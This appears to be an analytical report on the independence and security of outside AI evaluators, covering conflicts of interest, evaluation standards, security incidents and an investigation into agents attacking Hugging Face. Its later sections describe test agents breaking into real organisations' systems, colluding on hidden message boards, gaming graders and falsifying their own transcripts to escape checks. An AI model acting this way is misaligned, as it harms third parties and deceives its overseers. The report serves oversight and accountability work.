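David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reported. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This rules out fees from AI companies, but a donor can own a large part of an AI company without being an executive there.

Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, made a more detailed accusation on 14 September. He claimed that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helps fund METR through the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, and that his wealth includes a stake in Anthropic. Protos reported the claim without verifying it, but gave some of the public evidence. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes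 later put the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not go to Coefficient. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, but it lists private investments only in general categories. It is therefore plausible but unproven that money from Anthropic shares reached METR.

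Moskovitz's reply refutes the suggestion that he profits personally, but a foundation also has a financial interest in the value of its assets. If the foundation held the full 0.8% of Anthropic, a 1% fall in the company's value would cost the foundation about $77 million, more than METR raised in those six months.

It is much harder to show that any of this has affected METR's findings. Bass alleged that METR's reviews of Anthropic were suspiciously positive, but in May METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument about automated research. METR's November finding that Anthropic had understated its acceleration is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. The finding embarrassed Anthropic, but investors may have been pleased to hear that its models were improving so fast.

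In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman extended the criticism to most of the field. He argued that wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. One of his examples is Guidelight, whose chief executive previously advised OpenAI and worked for a philanthropy linked to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if oil companies had the same links to a charity that funded their environmental inspectors.

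Bak-Coleman also criticized METR by applying its own conflict-of-interest test to donors. METR asks staff working on an assessment to imagine publishing the full details of their conflicts, and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. The test wasn't written for donors, but it is a sensible question to ask about them as well as staff.

His objection is partly answered by the fact that few people outside the developers know how to do this work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that banning everyone with previous connections to a frontier developer would be impractical and undesirable. A reply to a similar complaint in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* was that movement between industry and oversight is common in regulation. These are good reasons to hire former employees of AI companies,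 but they don't justify leaving those people's past jobs out of a report.

### What the Forum's letter asks for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, has tried to write rules for these ties. On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, the Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets five conditions for embedded evaluation. It had more than 100 signatories, and the early ones included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and several people who work for evaluators.

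The letter says that for an evaluator to be independent, frontier developers should not own or govern it, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control, disclose its conflicts of interest, and reduce them where it can. Accenture appears to break the rule against other significant business. The letter allows a direct fee, provided Anthropic pays the same whatever Accenture finds.

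A developer should embed more than one organisation, with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, so it can add others, and OpenAI has signed four assessors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly cautioned in September against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

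To be transparent, evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to speak to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say. Developers may redact reports only through a time-limited process, to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's lowest tier does not meet this standard because its evaluators need the company's approval to publish.

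A developer should not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions or reasonable methods. The letter mentions lawsuits, and also calls for funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence they will stay funded after delivering bad news. Direct payment by the developer is hardest to defend on this point, because the developer can let the contract lapse.

Evaluators should have the same access to information as senior employees doing comparable risk assessments, except for data belonging to customers and other third parties. They should also be able to talk candidly with relevant staff one to one. METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to this, but Apollo's list of approved interviewees at OpenAI does not.

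### AEF-1 and its alleged loopholes

The letter recommends a more detailed standard, AEF-1 ("Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations"), as an example of how to put such conditions into practice. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits AEF-1 to Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster, George Balston and several others, and dates the current text of version 1 to 4 December 2025.

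Evaluators wrote much of the standard that defines their independence. Stosz works at Transluce, Foster at METR and another author, Samira Nedungadi, at SecureBio. All three organisations were among the first to adopt the standard, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) listed it among its staff's contributions. Practitioners normally write the first rules for a new profession, but outsiders have good reason to check them.

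Section 2.2 prohibits a developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the team that evaluates its system. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest "relevant to the evaluation", and a checklist covers particular kinds, such as a competitor owning shares in the evaluator. An evaluator could apparently disclose such a conflict and still meet this part of the standard.

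After Bak-Coleman's first essay, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, but it did not reassure him. In his reply, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he imagined a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During an evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman argued that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts. The standard's wording supports some of his criticisms more than others.

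Bak-Coleman's criticism on employment is the strongest. The checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, so someone who left one of those companies last month, or has a job offer from one, can truthfully answer no. Disclosure rules at scientific journals usually cover past ties too, going back 48 months at PNAS. He found a former OpenAI employee among the contributors to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

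In another case, one of the METR evaluators who assessed Anthropic that autumn was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman's link for this goes to the disclosures in METR's own report, which suggests that METR told readers about the talks even though the checklist question did not require it. METR deserves credit for that, but a less careful evaluator could have left the talks out.

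He is also right that section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking that rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held. His example, Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, is weak because, as he acknowledges, there is no evidence that it gives Anthropic any control. The Forum's later letter closes the gap in section 2.2 by saying that no frontier company should own or govern an embedded evaluator.

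The complaints about family and donors are only partly justified. Section 2.4's general duty to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation is wider than the checklist, and could easily cover a sister's shares or a major donor's stake. An evaluator that hid either one could therefore break the standard even if it answered every specific question truthfully. But the evaluator decides what is relevant under the general duty, and people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. Adding two questions, about close relatives and major donors, would fix most of this problem.

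Bak-Coleman's remaining criticism is that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. This is true of any disclosure rule. Nearly every evaluator hopes to get access again, so readers would learn nothing new if evaluators disclosed it.

### Which remedy removes which tie?

A pooled levy would collect money from all frontier developers and let a separate body pay the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposed an AI Assessment Fund of this kind, arguing that philanthropy was too unpredictable and small to support the field. It suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, provide the initial money. That would start the fund quickly, but if the developers also ran it, they could jointly favour evaluators that caused them no trouble. If contributions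 were voluntary, a developer could stop paying after a bad report. A compulsory levy under independent managers would avoid both problems.

If governments funded evaluators, developers would not control the money. But evaluators would then depend on officials, who might cut their budgets after lobbying.

Under random assignment, an independent body would keep a list of qualified teams and draw one for each assessment. The developer could still pay, but it could not choose a lenient evaluator, and the evaluator could not get more work by being lenient. The body would have to draw from teams with the right expertise for each assessment. It would also need a reasonably long list. If only three teams could examine a training run, each would soon return to the same developer, whose staff might remember its last report and be less helpful. Researchers have tested changes to how auditors are paid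 and assigned in another industry, but nobody has yet done so with frontier AI.

| Tie | Compulsory pooled levy | Government funding | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Removes dependence on one developer | Removes it, but creates dependence on officials | Leaves the fee, but the developer can't choose who earns it |
| Free computing | Removes it if the fund buys the tokens | Removes it if the budget covers tokens | Leaves it |
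| Other business | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Ownership | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Past and future jobs | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them |
| Donors | Removes them if the fund replaces donations | Removes them if the budget replaces donations | Leaves them |
| Hope of being invited back | Leaves it if developers still choose | Leaves it if developers still choose | Removes most of it if the list is long |

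A levy combined with random assignment would therefore deal with most of the pressure that comes from money and access. Other business, ownership and jobs would need separate rules. A ban on other business and ownership looks workable, because it would exclude a firm like Accenture but few of the nonprofits. Jobs are harder to write a rule for, because a ban would exclude many of the field's most capable people.

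Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before evaluators can join a developer they assessed or one of its competitors, which would reduce the temptation to write with a future employer in mind. They also suggest rotating reviewers between successive reviews so that they don't grow too close to a company's staff. But cooling-off periods make recruitment harder, and each new team has to learn the developer's systems again. If an evaluator has too few people to rotate, Charnock and colleagues propose that its staff who are not embedded periodically review the findings. At Anthropic, this would require changing the terms, because METR's other staff are not allowed to see the work of the six embedded there.

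## How are secrets and systems protected?

The information barrier between METR's six embedded staff and their colleagues limits how far Anthropic's secrets can spread. Developers fear leaks to rivals, who may benefit from learning even a release date or one detail of a training method. Giving outsiders access also exposes developers to other risks.

One risk is theft. An intruder who copied a model's weights could run it indefinitely and train away its safeguards. But outside testers rarely hold the weights. They usually reach a model through an API key, a secret code that identifies their account, and a thief who steals the key can use the model only until somebody cancels the key. The thief could still do a lot of damage if the key gives access to a model with its safeguards off. Customer data is a separate problem because it belongs to people who never agreed to show it to an evaluator.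 Anthropic does not let METR's team see any of it. The tests themselves can also harm outsiders, as several did in the summer of 2026.

### How METR guards what it knows

METR described its safeguards in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only one project can use. Staff can log in to most services only from approved devices, and only approved programs can run on METR's computers.

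At METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can send it requests or read its answers. They give it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Each evaluation has its own private copy of METR's software, so an intruder who took over one researcher's account should be able to reach only that researcher's projects.

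Conversation is harder to control, so new staff practise answering awkward questions. In its policy, METR warns that even a denial can reveal information. If a researcher truthfully says that METR isn't testing Google's next model or Meta's, then declines to answer about OpenAI's, the listener can guess that METR is testing OpenAI's. METR also warns staff about betting on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

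These rules limit what the public can learn from some of the people who know most about frontier models. Staff may not use non-public information when they comment on developers. Outside official communications, METR also asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a particular ability.

### Two attacks on METR

In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, which it considered near-misses.

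In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in an app the researcher had built largely with AI silently turned off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, took an API key for publicly available models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

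The developer had given METR the credits for free, which helped to hide the theft. METR had no bill to check and could not set a spending limit on the key. METR was also accustomed to heavy traffic and strange error messages from its own tests.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and perhaps access to frontier models, and they used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. During the same period, METR accidentally introduced a flaw into the website where it publishes transcripts of its tests. A visitor could have used the flaw to read unpublished data, including some sensitive model outputs that METR had put in the site's database by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward.

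METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. The evidence for March is strong, because the stolen key gave access only to public models and an outside security firm, Calif, confirmed METR's findings. METR depended more on luck in May, because its barriers between projects could not protect transcripts stored in the wrong database. The attackers tried the faulty part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

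METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, started reviewing researchers' apps before they go online, added spending alerts where it could, and hired a security lead. At the end of August it was still planning to hire a full-time security engineer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. A nonprofit of METR's size can't match that, which is a good reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developer's own machines.

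### What controls on embedded teams cost

Embedded teams mostly work this way already. METR's staff at Anthropic use company hardware, and Transluce will use devices and a workspace that OpenAI provides. (Transluce is not accepting payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing.) However, a company can usually see what people do on its machines. If Transluce's staff searched for every record of one failed test, OpenAI might learn where the investigation was heading before anyone had asked it a question. An agreement could deal with this by letting the developer read activity logs only when it suspects a leak. With that condition, company devices seem to be the control that reduces independence least.

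OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Developers presumably screen their own staff too, but a company could use a vague security concern to keep out its toughest critic. The field is so small that rejecting two or three people might exclude the only ones with the right skills. Publishing how many people OpenAI rejects, and the general reasons, would discourage abuse of the screening.

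In October, Reuters reported that developers and evaluators were discussing whether company employees should watch embedded teams as they worked. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying a secret, but with another employee listening, an engineer is unlikely to say that a manager ignored a warning. According to Reuters, METR proposed that month that developers allow private interviews with staff, and an observer would defeat the purpose of those interviews.

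Staff may already be nervous. CNBC reported that, after the dismissals at OpenAI that autumn, Mikita Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed Balesni's characterisation. A tolerable compromise would be for observers to be present when a team handles something like model weights, but never during interviews.

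Reuters also reported a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Its effect on the supply of evaluators depends on whether it applies to individuals or whole organisations. Suppose three organisations each have 12 qualified people, and each developer needs a team of six. If the ban applies to individuals, six developers can have a team at once. If it applies to organisations, only three can, and half the experts have no embedded work. METR has staff at Anthropic and has also agreed to assess OpenAI, so an organisation-wide ban would have forced it to choose between them.

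Barring individuals from working for rival developers is reasonable, because they can't unlearn the training methods they have seen. Combined with barriers inside the evaluator, this gives much of the protection that barring whole organisations would. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors also include cooling-off periods. These can protect both secrets and independence, but they keep scarce people from other work.

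### When tests reached real systems

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that tests by two outside partners had let its models act beyond the intended boundary. The partners were the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that builds and runs environments for testing AI models' hacking skills. In both cases, the models had to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data, and they were running with reduced safeguards.

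AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had authorised them to attack only the practice network, but had not told them how they could use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that it had sometimes been narrowly avoided.

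AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. The behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI had general security monitoring but no system designed to watch the agents during the test.

Irregular's tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but a setup mistake left them connected. A fictional target shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had already described how Claude models in Irregular's environments broke into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. Meta later disclosed a similar breach.

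Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which had gone wrong. That is about one run in 23,500, but developers run so many of these tests that even a rare failure is likely eventually. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic discovered it only in late July, and the two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

### Who was responsible for containment?

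AISI was mainly responsible for containment in its own tests, since it ran the environment and chose to open the internet connection. Responsibility for the Irregular tests is more divided. According to CyberScoop, Irregular said it had provided internet access "unintentionally". Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that there was no internet access, and it blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Either company could have checked the connection before the tests or watched the logs during them. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and later admitted that its security work that spring had missed outside evaluations in particular.

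Irregular disclosed less. Its published findings omitted the total number of incidents and whether anyone had notified the third parties, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that the company treated the known cases as a single issue but also referred to "many different incidents". Outsiders had few ways to resolve this. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* noted that no independent regulator checks whether a test environment is safe.

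Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside teams, and by 31 August had resumed them under new practices. By default, the tests now run without internet access, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. The tester should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and should confirm that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it. The tester should instruct the model not to use the internet rather than tell it that it has no access, which may be false. A monitor should follow each run live and, if the model goes out of bounds, end the run and alert a person.

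AISI is making similar changes and will require staff to justify internet access each time. OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, approves internet access and handles incidents. METR said an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

Tighter containment makes a test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. It also gives developers more influence over outside testers' methods. For instance, Anthropic now works with a tester to decide whether a run that needs internet access can be reliably stopped. That influence seems justified for hacking tests, where strangers bear the risk, but containment would be a poor reason for a developer to supervise an evaluator who is reading documents.

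### Who should pay when a test harms a stranger?

A developer and a tester can agree in their contract how to split the cost of an accident, but they can't sign away the rights of a victim who never agreed to the test. Suppose a test causes $2 million of damage and the contract assigns 40% to the tester. In many legal systems, if both companies were at fault, the victim could collect the full $2 million from the developer, which would then have to recover $800,000 from the tester.

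The law on the rest is unsettled. The Record noted in August that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. The companies had not said whether they had notified regulators or whether any victims were considering legal action. Hacking offences are hard to apply because they generally require a person to have intended or known about the unauthorised access, and the companies say nobody did. A negligence claim looks more promising, since it would depend on whether the companies took reasonable care. After the summer of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that such an accident was unforeseeable.

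According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November over what Attorney General Rob Bonta described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The best-known incident, the Hugging Face break-in, began in OpenAI's own systems, so the lawsuit may not settle how a developer and an outside tester should share blame.

In most cases the developer should compensate the victim first. It agreed to reduce the safeguards and can best afford the cost, and the victim may not know which contractor ran the test. The developer could then recover a share from a tester that had been careless, which would give testers more reason to check their networks. That share would be capped, because unlimited liability might leave a small nonprofit unable to get insurance, and a developer could threaten it with a claim after a critical report. In AISI's case, though, the government should pay for any resulting harm,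 since a government body ran the environment and chose to connect it to the internet.

A victim can't claim compensation for a break-in it doesn't know about, and at least two of the organisations Claude broke into found out only when Anthropic told them. Contracts for these tests should therefore require whichever company discovers a break-in to tell the victim promptly and keep the records a court would need.

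## What happened when outsiders investigated the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tests. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw, but for an estimated 30–40% of the programs this was impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal server and began working together on ways to cheat. They found login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet, and hundreds of agents then joined an attack on the company's systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

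### The terms

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July, and the team arrived that evening. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August, for a total of six days. METR took no fee.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, though virtually all the records came from 7 July or later. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the internal server on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July. The period excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

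The two sides also agreed on seven questions the investigators could ask. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, and whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

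About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't take data directly from OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset from staff. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

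OpenAI was more generous with computing. It gave the investigators free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that accounted for the other 5% of the agents, and switched off the cybersecurity filters that had at first hindered the analysis. It also raised the team's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of computing.

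The investigators had the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI let them quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. Their private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model. It commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

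### How the evidence grew

The investigators eventually saw more than the written terms provided for. On the first visit they started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI soon added about 200 more, and handed over the full contents of the main message board late on the last day. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators could not tell what the search had missed.

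On the second visit, the team checked how much of the activity the transcripts covered by drawing messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could identify the agent behind only three of them. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

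Between those visits, the team asked for broader records but offered to go ahead without them if it could disclose in its report that they were missing. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything. In the next draft, the team warned that it might have missed important events. OpenAI then invited the investigators back to see a much larger collection, this time gathered with a simple search that they could check. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts included the likely authors of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages, although parts of many transcripts were still missing.

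The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier scan for deception had missed this. If OpenAI had insisted on the original two days, the report would have lacked one of its most important findings. The investigators' right to publish a plain statement of what they had not seen seems to have given them some leverage, although OpenAI could have refused the third visit and let the report appear with that statement in it.

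### Using a model to investigate itself

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take one person about 50 hours to read. The team's three members could not have read even a handful of these transcripts properly in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the transcripts, classified behaviour and picked out passages for the team to inspect. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check.

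The agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A scan for falsified records missed the falsification by the agent that had started the message board.

The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

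METR acknowledged a more basic weakness in the analysis, which would not have held up if GPT-5.6 Sol had been lying. Copies of that model had joined the attack and knowingly cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity. The investigators saw no specific lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one. A model from a different developer would have been a useful check. OpenAI would presumably not have wanted its confidential transcripts on a rival's servers, but a model with downloadable weights could have run on OpenAI's own machines.

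With more time, the investigators could have checked more by hand, but even a large team could not have read everything. Investigators will probably have to rely on AI for incidents of this size, and it matters a great deal which model they use and who supplies it.

### What they found, and what they couldn't ask

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. They also found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was graded. Early accounts had said that the motive was to steal the answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce those. They believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not switched on such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they had.

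This belief also explains most of the concealment. Agents falsified actions or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases the team found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the grader. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but the scans found only rare, weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but this seldom stopped them. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

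These findings are substantial for six days' work, and OpenAI's first public account had not included them. But they describe what the agents did and thought, and the terms of the investigation kept the team from finding out why they acted and thought that way. For example, an OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many took orders from strangers on a message board. The team could not follow this up because examining the training was out of scope. It also could not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. With access to the main model, the team could have rerun parts of the episode with a solvable task to see whether the agents still joined in.

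### Blumenthal's letter and the replies

The narrow range of dates soon became a political problem for OpenAI. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites, according to its article *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose these hijackings.

On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit", citing The New York Times, and had allowed data from only one week. He referred to nearly 20,000 posts by agents on the German site. He asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested, whether it had told them about the site, and when its board's safety committee had learned of the breaches. He wanted answers by 24 September and presented the affair as a reason to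 require independent audits.

The complaint about the single week is slightly wrong about the formal terms, which covered 18 days, but close to right about the evidence, because the investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July. These dates could exclude relevant activity, such as the posts on the German site. According to the letter, the researchers who found the posts believed that OpenAI knew about the site by June and had taken steps to cut off access, which would put much of the activity there before the investigation began. Blumenthal's description of the agents as afraid of being caught is less accurate, since the report found that they were mostly worried about an automated grader.

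OpenAI had given the investigators its reasons for the dates, and those reasons make sense if the investigation was only about the attack on Hugging Face. The company also told the Wall Street Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to ensure that outside groups could not see its intellectual property. The newspaper's story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported that the scope of METR's work had at times caused friction inside OpenAI.

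The investigators praised OpenAI for letting them investigate while its own inquiry was still under way and for sharing more data when they asked. They called the result "an excellent precedent". METR admitted, as it had with the Frontier Risk Report, that its need for good relations with developers had affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. The worry that a harsh report might discourage the next company from inviting outside investigators had also affected them, but the team stood by its conclusions.

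The investigation set an excellent precedent for speed, with outsiders arriving within days and publishing within a month, but a poor one for scope. OpenAI let the team investigate its agents but not the company's own conduct, and the public needed to know about both. OpenAI published its own account of the incident on the same day as the independent report. The investigators had not seen that account in advance, and their terms did not include checking it, but a casual reader could easily have assumed that one document confirmed the other.

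### Three dismissals

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and had argued internally that METR would not get enough access.

The dismissals followed a search for the source of a leak. On 1 September The Information had reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security staff later asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times, the staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with an outside safety researcher to delete automatically. Balesni said the security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denied leaking anything to The Information.

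OpenAI said it fired the three for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what they had described in public, and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that each had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

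The researchers said they had never shared confidential information with outsiders and had received no written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had blamed how he communicated with METR but had not said which messages it meant. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, but said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets first.

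Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she still had access from earlier work, had asked the company to remove it, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem, but did not say publicly what was.

Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI's public account is too vague to test. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it can't properly publish, and a company is entitled to investigate leaks of its model designs. But it dismissed the person who dealt with the auditors, and he says this was partly because of how he dealt with them.

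Whoever is right, an engineer who knows that Korbak lost his job, but not which message crossed the line, has good reason to say as little as possible to an evaluator. Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The Hugging Face investigators had depended on staff who answered questions freely, including the researcher who brought up the training in collaboration. A document request probably wouldn't have revealed that, because the team didn't know to ask about it.

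The three researchers' parting letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, called this a key early test of whether the company meant to repair the damage. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its agreement with Apollo the following month set a clear but restrictive rule that limits free conversation to approved staff.

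### METR's proposal and the inquiry at Anthropic

METR had published a plan for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. METR wanted developers to systematically record incidents of agents misbehaving, and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Six of the seven questions in the Hugging Face investigation resembled ones in the plan. The main thing the investigation left out was the plan's search for causes, in which investigators would look through training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

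METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was the narrower kind. It would be a good first stage if a second followed. In November, METR agreed to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, and that work may answer some of the questions about causes.

Anthropic agreed to something closer to the full plan in September, after Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests built by Irregular.

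| | METR's proposal | Hugging Face investigation | Inquiry at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable if both sides agree |
| Period | Long enough to trace the behaviour back to training | 26 June to 13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents |
| Models | All those involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Not announced |
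| Training data | Searches, and ideally retraining experiments | Out of scope | Not announced |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |

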